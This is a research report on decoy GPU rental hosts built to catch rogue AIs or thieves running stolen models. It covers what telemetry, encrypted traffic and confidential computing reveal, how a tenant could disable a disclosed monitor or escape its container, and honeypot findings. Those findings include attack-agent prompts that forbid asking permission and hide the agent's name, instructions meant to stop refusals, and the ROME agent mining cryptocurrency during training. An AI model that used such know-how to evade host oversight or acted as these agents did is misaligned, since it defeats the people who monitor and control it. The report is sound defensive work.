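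Power, memory use and traffic can often show which part of an AI system is on the machine. An agent whose model runs elsewhere keeps exchanging messages with that model's provider. A model server receives requests and sends back small amounts of text. A machine running a fragment of a model handles far more data per token, because it passes on the long list of numbers that one layer produces for the next. In Llama 3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB at 16 bits each, while a token in a reply is only a few characters of text. Encryption barely changes these volumes, so the host could probably recognise a fragment and estimate how many tokens it was processing.

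Traffic volume could also show that a tenant was copying a model to another computer, as the Palisade agents did. Even at 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, which would stand out on a machine that had previously sent only text, and the host could compare the amount of data sent with the size of the weights. However, customers normally copy a model off the rented machine after fine-tuning it. The destination might help a little, since a company's storage account is less worrying than a GPU server rented an hour earlier, but people move their work between rented servers too.

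Timing over several days shows when the tenant is active. A person typing commands will usually stop to sleep, and a chatbot's load tends to follow the waking hours of its users, which may give a rough idea of their time zone. An autonomous agent could work around the clock, but so could an unattended training job or scheduled program.

### What encrypted conversations give away

Chatbots often send each piece of a reply as soon as they generate it. Encryption adds a small, fixed amount to the size of each piece, so an observer can estimate the length of the original text, and can also see how long each piece took to arrive. Researchers have used these lengths and timings to infer a surprising amount about what people discuss with AI models.

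*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%. *NetEcho* (2025) extends this approach to services that send several tokens together, by first estimating how many tokens each packet holds.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted replies. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For 17 of the models, the classifiers did so almost perfectly. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 models, the classifiers would find 5% to 20% of money laundering conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic.

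That projection is probably too optimistic. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce on average two or three false alarms and 0.05 to 0.2 correct detections, so most alarms would be wrong. The experiment clearly shows that encrypted replies reveal their topic, but it is too small to show that an observer could reliably find very rare conversations.

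Other researchers have tried to identify the software instead of the topic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, which learns the traffic patterns of known agents to recognise which one a person is using. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, as 0.866 out of 1. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers identifying models and the tasks that teams of agents are working on, including when the observer sees only some of the agents. It also warns that earlier methods for recognising websites from encrypted traffic performed worse on real networks than in the laboratory.

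These methods matter most to a decoy host when the tenant has a virtual machine or a whole computer, because the host of a container can usually copy the text before it is encrypted. They also require examples of the model or agent, so they would help little with a program that an AI had written for itself. A self-sufficient rogue AI, with its model and agent on one machine, would expose less data to this kind of analysis than a customer using a commercial chatbot.

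The results also suggest that telemetry can harm privacy. Power and temperature readings reveal little about what a tenant is writing, but packet sizes can reveal the subject of a conversation. An operator that wants to avoid reading its tenants' content would have to leave their files alone and also limit how it analyses their traffic.

| Question | What the signals can tell the host |
|---|---|
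| Is the tenant training a model or running inference? | Usually answerable from NVML readings, less reliably if the tenant disguises the work |
| How much computation is the tenant doing? | An upper limit from the hardware and rental time; only a rough estimate from energy |
| When is the tenant active? | Answerable from power or traffic, though many automated jobs run day and night |
| Which parts of an AI system are on the machine? | Often possible to infer from destinations and traffic volumes |
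| Has the tenant copied a model elsewhere? | A large upload suggests it, but doesn't show what the data was or why the tenant sent it |
| Which weights is the tenant running? | Not answerable, because different models can produce the same readings |
| What is the work for? | Not answerable, apart from hints from destinations and conversation topics |
| Who controls the tenant, a person or an AI? | Not answerable, because the same software produces the same signals for either |

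## What do encryption and confidential computing hide from the host?

Even when a tenant encrypts its traffic, the host can see how much data it sends, where and when. What encryption hides depends on whether the data is at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use in a running program's memory. A tenant can encrypt data at rest and in transit on almost any rented machine. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to calculate with.

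If a tenant keeps a model on an encrypted disk, a host that copies the disk gets what look like random bytes. It can't read the file's header, look up its hash or compare the weights with those of known models. But to run the model, the tenant has to unlock the disk and load the weights into main memory and then into the GPU. On an ordinary machine, the host can access both, along with the disk's key, which is kept in memory because the machine needs it to read files. Disk encryption therefore protects the weights before the tenant first loads them, and after the rental ends if the host copied neither the weights nor the key. Encrypting network traffic has the same weakness, since the data is in plain text on the machine before it leaves.

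### Calculating on encrypted data

A tenant could avoid this problem by never decrypting its data on the host's machine. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original numbers. The host could therefore compute encrypted replies to the tenant's encrypted prompts without being able to read either.

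This is extremely slow. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put the overhead at up to 10,000 times, in both running time and data size, and report that even simple image-recognition models take minutes per run. At that rate, a one-second reply would take nearly three hours. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from earlier research, not a test on a large language model, but they conclude that the method isn't practical for such models. The tenant would also need a trusted computer elsewhere to hold the key and read the replies, which an AI running entirely on rented machines might not have.

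### Splitting a model between hosts

Splitting a model between several hosts takes far less computation than homomorphic encryption, but it hides less than it seems to. A host that runs ten middle layers holds their weights unencrypted and receives lists of numbers instead of text. If the model is private, the host can't easily turn those numbers back into words because it lacks the other layers.

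If the model is public, the host may be able to identify the model from the layers it has, using a test like Zhu and colleagues'. It could then download the remaining layers and finish the calculation itself, which would give it the model's prediction for each next token. These predictions should usually be close to what the model wrote. The host could record the lists of numbers and process them later, so it wouldn't need to keep up with the tenant.

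Splitting also works only if the hosts don't cooperate, and one operator could list several machines under different names. Splitting therefore best protects a tenant with a private model and unrelated hosts. That tenant could be a thief with stolen weights or a rogue AI running its own weights, which is a problem for a decoy's operator.

### The protected virtual machine

With confidential computing, the machine decrypts the data only inside hardware that blocks the machine's owner from reading it. Researchers call this protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). For AI workloads, it usually starts with a confidential virtual machine, which needs a server processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

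As Gu and colleagues describe, each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or shut it down, but it can't read the private memory. This defeats the memory dumps that are routine on ordinary virtual machines and is why Google's scanner can't read Confidential VMs. The processor also stops other devices from reading the private memory directly, so NVIDIA's Argus software shouldn't be able to inspect it from a BlueField card.

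The protection ends at the edge of the virtual machine. The machine's network traffic and disk data still pass through the host, and Chrapek and colleagues warn that users of TDX have to encrypt the file system themselves. A tenant that saves its weights or conversation logs to an unencrypted virtual disk gives the host a copy, even if the processor protects its memory well. A decoy's operator is probably more likely to learn something from this sort of mistake than from a flaw in the hardware.

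### The GPU and the link to it

In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and a firewall blocks the host from reading that region over PCIe. The same firewall made nearly all of Gu and colleagues' register reads return zero. Inside the region, the GPU processes the tenant's weights and prompts unencrypted. Once its compute units start using the region, they can't write outside it. Only the engines that copy data in and out can, and they encrypt the data they send out.

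The GPU and the virtual machine are each blocked from the other's protected memory, so they need a way to exchange data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the procedure:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it and the GPU agree on a secret key through a handshake that the host can watch but can't learn the key from.
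2. To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into its protected region.
4. Results go back the same way.

The host can read the bounce buffer, but finds only encrypted data there. Each message includes a tag that reveals tampering, and both sides count the messages, so an old message sent again fails the check. On newer machines, a direct encrypted connection can replace the buffer if both the processor and the GPU support it.

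NVIDIA's confidential mode also cuts off several sources of information that earlier sections described. The small management computer on the motherboard, which normally has access to detailed GPU data, gets only basic information about the card's health. The GPU turns off its performance counters because they could reveal what the tenant is computing, so the host can't use a method like Wave to estimate the model's size. When the tenant leaves, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it, so neither the host nor a later user can find the tenant's data on the card.

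### Attestation and the release of keys

A host could claim protections that its machine lacks, so the tenant needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and what software it has loaded. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU uses this key to derive a second one, with which it signs a report containing up to 64 measurements, each a hash of part of the GPU's firmware or configuration.

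According to Gu and colleagues, a checking program then follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's report back to NVIDIA, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It also downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements and compares them with those in the report. The processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine. Any mismatch means the tenant shouldn't trust the machine.

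Attestation makes it difficult for a host to cheat unnoticed. For example, NVIDIA offers a developer mode that encrypts data as usual but leaves the performance counters on. A host could try to use this mode on tenants, but the attestation report identifies a GPU running in it and attestation fails, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

A careful tenant uploads its model in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on another computer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes sending the key to the virtual machine only after the reports pass. Until then, the host has only an encrypted file. The process is automatic, so an AI agent could carry it out as easily as a company's deployment script.

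The host can also learn a little about the tenant from this process. It can usually see connections to NVIDIA's checking services, which suggest that the tenant is being careful. It can also see the address that the key came from. That address might belong to a commercial key service, which would reveal little, or to another of the tenant's machines. As with homomorphic encryption, a rogue AI would need somewhere trustworthy to keep the first key. But once it had one confidential machine, that machine could check the next and pass the key on.

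### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300 for large data centres and the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller server card. Chrapek and colleagues point out that older chips such as the A100 don't have the mode.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition |
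|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall keeps the host out of protected GPU memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption of data in GPU memory | No | Probably not | Yes |
| GPUs in one protected virtual machine | One, or exactly eight in a special mode | Up to eight | One, as of August 2025 |
| Encryption between GPUs | No | Yes | No NVLink |

The biggest practical difference is for models that need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but leaves NVLink unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to get because the technology is proprietary.

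Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but support for the feature came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed a limit of one B200 per confidential virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user with eight GPUs couldn't get NVLink to appear and was told that support would come in a later release. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) were running models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, as described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

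Many tenants won't need it, because a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fits on one B200. The card has about 183 GB of usable memory, which leaves about 43 GB for the model's key-value cache.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a close relative of the B200, does. Asad and Grunseid also describe data as staying encrypted in the B200's memory, but their paper measures speed and assumes the security rather than testing it. NVIDIA's documents don't settle the matter outright. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys that encrypt and decrypt the memories of the virtual machine and the GPU, but they are describing both Hopper and Blackwell, and Chrapek and colleagues report that the memory of the H100, a Hopper GPU, is unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVLink encryption and the direct link to the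 processor as Blackwell's improvements, but not memory encryption. The August 2025 release notes describe the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in almost the same words, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry adds that data moving between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted.

That difference makes sense because the memory of an H100 or B200 is inside the same package as the GPU, where tapping it would probably destroy the chip. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, which are easier to reach. The B200 therefore most likely blocks access to its memory instead of encrypting it, as the H100 does. This matters little to a decoy's operator, who can't get through the firewall in either case.

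NVIDIA's next generation of hardware extends confidential computing from one server to a whole rack. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit.

### How much confidential mode slows a model

Few tenants would ask for the protection if it made models much slower, but Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 and found that confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens per second, by only 4% to 8%. The loss was smaller when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer ones.

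*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable test, in which one H100 switched repeatedly between three models, loading each when requests for it arrived. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting the models each time they moved to the GPU. For a tenant that loads one model and keeps it there, this happens only once.

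Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed inference by about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% in a badly configured one. They traced much of that gap to the time programs take to submit work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. In a simulated model that submitted about 181 pieces of work per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as one piece reduced that ratio to 1.04.

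NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on B300s. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but its results range from 92.5% to 99%, depending on the number of users and prompt length.

| Benchmark | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One model on an H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Switching between three models on an H100 | 31% to 41% |
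| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, well configured | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200s, badly configured | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | One large model on B300s | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The last four rows come from companies with an interest in selling confidential computing, but their results broadly match the university tests. A tenant that runs one model and sets it up properly has little reason to avoid the mode on grounds of speed.

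A tenant with a small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 inside protected Intel processors. With few or short requests, this was cheaper than using a confidential GPU, which cost up to twice as much per token. A cautious AI with a small model might therefore rent an ordinary-looking server without ever looking at GPU listings.

### Where tenants can get it

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in production, and that no cloud offered confidential Blackwell cards. Smaller platforms have since appeared. Super Protocol (2026), a platform for confidential AI, lists the RTX PRO 6000 server card as supported when the machine has a recent Intel or AMD server processor. It lists support for NVIDIA's rack-sized GB200 and GB300 systems as still to come.

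These requirements exclude the typical hobbyist host, whose gaming PC has neither a suitable processor nor a suitable GPU. Most tenants on Vast.ai rent containers, so they already accept, knowingly or not, a host that can inspect their workload. A decoy without confidential mode wouldn't stand out among these listings, though it might among data-centre machines if most of them had it.

### What still leaks

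Gu and colleagues looked for information that still reaches the host when an H100 is in confidential mode. The driver controls the GPU by putting commands in a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the commands but not metadata such as their sequence numbers and the pointers that mark which command comes next, so the host can see when the driver sends commands and when the GPU responds. By changing the pointers, a hostile host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

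The host can learn a little more from timing. Gu and colleagues logged all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so the host could use the delay to estimate a transfer's size. The host can also see when the GPU erases memory, because the driver signs those instructions without encrypting them.

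These transfers carry small amounts of control data. Weights and prompts travel separately, through NVIDIA's CUDA software. Gu and colleagues couldn't examine that route properly because the software is closed-source, but they reason that the software must encrypt the data for the design to work. Slides for the paper conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

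None of these leaks would let a decoy's operator identify a model or read a sentence. They might show when the tenant is busy, but a power meter can do that more easily. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, so readings at the wall socket should be about as useful as before. Network traffic should also remain about as useful. On a machine with several tenants, timing can reveal more. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that someone renting one GPU can sometimes estimate the length of a model's replies on the GPU next to it, although this doesn't establish that the method works against a confidential virtual machine.

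Software flaws are a more serious threat to tenants. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of attacks on AMD's and Intel's protections that required firmware updates to fix. A host could deliberately leave its machine unpatched, but a tenant that checks the firmware version during attestation can refuse to send its key.

### TEE.fail

Most of these protections are meant to stop an owner who attacks through software, but an owner who can open the case can also attack the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hobbyist could observe the encrypted traffic between a modern server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

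Chuang and colleagues used this to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports that make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In two real applications, they ran GPU workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They also extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

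The weakness is in the processors' hardware memory encryption, which is deterministic. The same data can produce the same encrypted form each time, and an observer can exploit the resulting patterns. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change this on current processors. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. This requirement would stop most burglars at a data centre, but the owner of a rental machine already controls its kernel.

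In its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the researchers' work didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. That position fits Intel's expectation that customers will use its processors in data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use the technology precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but also list preventing devices on memory connections from leaking data as one of NVIDIA's goals. A $1,000 device built with second-hand parts may not count as sophisticated, but protecting main memory is the job of the processor's maker, not NVIDIA.

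Attestation is therefore worth much less to a tenant on a peer-to-peer marketplace than at a large cloud, because a valid report doesn't show that the stranger who owns the machine hasn't tampered with it. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some services have begun to adopt: proof that the machine is in a secure data centre, and a list of approved processors in known locations. A decoy in somebody's home would fail either check, while one in a certified data centre might pass, but its operator would then have to respect the physical protections too.

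A decoy's operator could in theory use the TEE.fail method to watch tenants that believed they were protected. To do this, the operator would have to give every customer a forged security guarantee, and most of those customers would be innocent.

### The decoy operator's choice

Without forgery, the operator can offer either genuine confidential computing or none. If it offers it and the tenant uses it properly, most of the methods in this report stop working. The operator can't read the weights, prompts, commands or files. It can still observe the rental period, the network traffic, the power draw and whatever the tenant leaves unencrypted by mistake. A host on a marketplace wouldn't have the tenant's account details.

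If the operator doesn't offer confidential computing, it may lose the tenants it most wants. A thief with a stolen model has a strong reason to hide the weights from the host, which might recognise them or sell them on. A rogue AI that understood how rentals work would have the same reason, and might also want to avoid being found and shut down. But confidential GPUs are scarcer, and an AI that badly needed a machine might take whatever was available. The first rogue AIs to rent GPUs may also be careless, as many human customers are.

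An ordinary decoy can therefore be useful, but its results come only from tenants that don't insist on protection. If it catches nothing for a year, that could mean that no rogue AIs are renting GPUs, or that they all rent confidential ones. Agents that avoid suspiciously cheap offers create the same problem, and making the decoy more convincing wouldn't solve it.

An operator with several machines could list some with confidential computing and some without. On the protected machines, it could see how many tenants check the attestation reports before sending any keys, and whether that number suddenly rises. A check is not suspicious in itself, since hospitals and banks have good reasons to insist on confidential computing. Comparing the two groups would mainly help the operator estimate how much it is missing on the ordinary machines.

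### A disclosed monitor inside the protected machine

The operator could also put a monitoring program inside the confidential virtual machine, tell tenants it is there, and publish the virtual machine's complete contents, including the monitor's source code. The tenant would run its software in a container inside that virtual machine. During attestation, the tenant would compare the processor's signed measurement with the published version. A match would show that the monitor was the one described and sent out only what the operator had promised. For example, the monitor might send the host a short alert if the tenant's program started copying model weights to another server, but never send the prompts.

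The monitor could use methods much like those for ordinary containers, because whoever controls the virtual machine's kernel can read the data inside it. While investigating the cause of the slowdown, Asad and Grunseid attached a probe to an encryption library, much as AgentSight does. Their probe was on the library that handles data coming back from the GPU, and it recorded 17,505 calls carrying 8.44 GiB. The GPU's performance counters would still be off, and NVIDIA's profiling tool turns off its GPU tracing in this mode, so the monitor would reveal more about what an agent wrote and did than about the calculations behind it.

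Keeping the monitor running is harder. The signed measurement covers only what the virtual machine loaded at the start, so a tenant with administrator rights could switch the monitor off later. The operator would have to withhold those rights, which would rule out tenants that need to modify the kernel. The monitor would also need to send regular signed messages to show that it was still working. Even then, a capable tenant might escape from its container through a flaw like NVIDIAScape and take control of the virtual machine, including the monitor.

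Another problem is how much the monitor should report. If it sends every prompt to the host, the tenant gains almost nothing from confidential computing. If it sends only alerts, the operator can't examine the evidence behind them, and a simple rule about copying weights would also flag customers who were backing up a fine-tuned model. A compromise would be to store the full record encrypted and give the key to an independent organisation, which could open the record after a serious alert. Tenants would have to trust that organisation, but might find this easier than trusting an anonymous host.

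The biggest drawback of disclosure is that it warns the tenants a decoy is meant to catch. A thief or a rogue AI that reads the listing can rent elsewhere, so the monitor would work more as a deterrent than as a trap. Deterrence might still be worthwhile if a large platform required the monitor on all its machines, since unmonitored GPUs would then be harder to find. A single decoy with a disclosed monitor would probably catch only tenants that hadn't read or understood the terms.

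Innocent tenants, though, would get more privacy than in an ordinary container, where the host can read everything and makes no promises about privacy. They would still have to trust the owner to be honest about the hardware. An owner with physical access could use the TEE.fail attack to forge the report that shows the monitor's limits, so a cautious customer would also want proof of where the machine is.

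## What have decoy AI servers and cloud monitors recorded so far?

No operator appears to have published results from a decoy GPU rental host. The closest evidence comes from decoys that visitors broke into or used without paying, and from two incidents in which companies had to work out what AI agents had done on their machines.

### Palisade's fake servers

In 2024, Palisade Research began running a trap for AI hackers, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025). It consisted of fake Linux servers at ten internet addresses in several countries, which could be logged into remotely over SSH. To attract attackers, the researchers gave the servers sensitive-looking domain names and got them listed on search engines that hackers use.

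Most attacks on servers like these come from simple scripts, so the researchers needed a way to identify the ones run by language models. They planted instructions in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One described a secret command that included the name of the first US president. A script would ignore this, but a language model might work out the name and type the command. A human might too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, which is faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a visitor had to pass both tests to count as a confirmed AI agent.

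In about three months, the servers in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which 8 might have come from AI agents. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven addresses. The number of potential agents had risen by just six in a year when AI agents became much better at hacking.

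Palisade's method may be missing some AI hackers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack tool that instructs its model to treat any text from a target as data and never as instructions. A tool like that would probably ignore Palisade's planted messages. The 1.7-second limit also dates from GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons at length before each command could be slow enough to pass for a human. Another possible explanation is that AI hackers had better targets than random SSH servers.

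Palisade could read the commands its visitors typed, but not the instructions behind them. The researchers tried to get those instructions by asking any agent that responded to the bait to describe its purpose. This failed in the one fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail.

Visitors also test the decoys. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) reports on eleven fake SSH servers that researchers in Prague ran for fifteen days. Of 177,622 logged-in sessions, 99.23% ended after a single command. In many sessions, the visitor looked up basic details of the machine, including its graphics hardware. In 2,178 sessions, the visitor checked whether the server really ran commands, for example by asking it to do arithmetic or to save a file and read it back. The decoys used a language model to invent their output, so they could fail such a check.

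### Decoys that pose as model servers

Other decoys imitate a language model server that somebody has left open to the internet. They usually pose as Ollama or as LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to various companies' models. Visitors send prompts and expect replies, rather than logging in and running commands.

Most visitors only want to know which models answer. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports that the title question appeared repeatedly in his decoy's logs, and he thinks the senders were looking for models to use rather than attack. GreyNoise recorded two addresses trying more than 73 different models with similarly harmless questions. Some of this activity is commercial. Pillar Security ran decoys and traced a scanning campaign to a marketplace that resells access to other people's models at a 40% to 60% discount, according to Techzine's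 *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, based on 14 decoys. About three quarters of the requests were for lists of models, version numbers and similar details, and only about 6% of addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Many of those addresses were checking what they had found. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a canned answer would fail.

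| Decoys | Period | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Eleven days from December 28, 2025 | 80,469 sessions from the two addresses |
| Pillar Security, in Techzine | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions |
| Symantec, in Help Net Security | Up to October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses |

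A few visitors connected a complete agent to these decoys. As in a model-only rental, the program stayed on the visitor's own computer, and the decoy received the agent's prompts as readable text.

Zenity Labs caught three such visitors in March 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent that looks for security flaws by attacking a system as an intruder would. Its instructions were never to ask for permission, to take at least 2,000 steps, and to keep the name "Strix" out of anything it sent to a target. The conversation then directed it at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt before it made any progress.

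The second visitor sent definitions of 150 hacking tools from a framework called HexStrike AI, but named no target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. Its requests also contained the names of a GitHub account and a project there. Zenity traced these to an anonymous user who was probably the operator.

Zenity therefore identified the tools, the instructions, one target and one likely operator from a small number of requests. It couldn't tell whether the attack on the auction site would have worked. The Strix prompt also includes a line giving the agent full authorisation to test the target, but that line appears to be part of the agent's standard text, so it isn't evidence of whether this site's owner had agreed. An operator with the owner's permission would have less reason to use a stranger's server.

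Symantec's decoy received a similar package in the summer of 2026, with about 74 tools. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and a setting the operators called "Skynet" was meant to keep it finding and infecting new machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the decoy did not execute the attacker's tools. Symantec therefore has a thorough description of what the agent was supposed to do but no record of it carrying out those instructions.

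### A longer look at one tool

The security company Sysdig got a much longer record in June 2026, from an open Ollama server that it could observe. A visitor used the server for about eight and a half hours on June 12 and another six and a half on June 14. The visitor's tool had separate stages for identifying a target's software, matching it to known flaws, writing an attack and searching the results for passwords, plus a stage that controlled the others. Each request contained the full instructions for one stage, so Clark could reconstruct the whole design.

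He could also see the tool change over time, which a single captured prompt would not have shown. New stages appeared during the first day, and the instructions for reading web pages went through three versions. On June 14 the tool started with everything its developer had added two days earlier.

The prompts described the targets as "authorized", which Clark treats as a way to keep the model cooperative. But every target was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the developer had apparently set up. The claim may therefore have been true, even though the developer was using someone else's server without permission. Clark leaves open whether the tool was meant for crime or legitimate testing.

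He contrasts this with an attack in May, in which Sysdig could observe an agent's actions but not its reasoning, because the model ran elsewhere. When that happens, investigators have to infer that a language model is involved at all. In a later case, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, they inferred this from the style and speed of the attack. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that the attacker's code contained detailed notes on why it took each step, which a human wouldn't bother to write, and that it once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but the code's style couldn't have revealed that a human had set up the infrastructure, obtained the first credentials and chosen the victim.

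### Sessions that arrived by mistake

Some people have sent work to a decoy without knowing it. On August 31, 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of internet attacks, published a diary entry about a decoy that posed as an Ollama server with a few unremarkable models. Ullrich explains in the centre's podcast, *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026), that visitors soon began asking for models the decoy had never offered. Somebody had apparently found the decoy and advertised it to clients as something better, such as the latest version of Claude Opus. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) adds that the decoy ended up in directories of "free" models for developers.

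The decoy then received a real coding session. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the diary, the request included the session's history, output from the user's files, the agent's working folders and the list of tools it could use. The decoy didn't trigger any of those tools, but Ullrich points out that whoever controls such a server can send back anything, including commands for the user's agent to run.

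The person whose text reaches a decoy server may have done nothing worse than trust a free offer, so the privacy of captured sessions is a serious matter. The operator can't assume that this person found the server, because the finder, the reseller and the user may be three different people.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which covers all of its decoys and nearly 10,000 attack attempts, describes a Codex user who accidentally sent a live session through one of the decoys. The session contained a scanner for finding open LiteLLM servers across the internet, along with its results so far. The user had probably added the decoy to a list of usable models without checking it carefully.

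Another group was running five AI agents on a schedule and had configured them to fall back on a Zenity decoy when its paid credits ran out. The group was evidently willing to pay for models when it could, so some people who use open model servers may also be tenants on cheap GPU marketplaces.

### The ROME alerts

None of these decoys ran the visitor's own model. The closest case is ROME, the experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training. It is also the closest to a host observing a tenant, because the first warning came from Alibaba's cloud monitoring a customer's machines, although that customer was a team affiliated with Alibaba.

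*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, explains that the agent was being trained with reinforcement learning. It attempted tasks in sandboxes, using tools and running code, and the training strengthened whatever led to success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The alerts showed attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

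The alerts did not show who or what was responsible. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, which was sensible because ordinary criminals trigger the same kind of alert. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware that mines cryptocurrency mostly on exposed AI servers and that researchers attribute to an Italian-speaking criminal seeking money. In Akamai's *Decentralized Threat*, attackers tried to get a decoy model server to install a miner disguised as part of the Linux kernel. The miner would have used at most half the processor and sent its traffic through a peer-to-peer network, where the usual blocks on mining traffic don't work.

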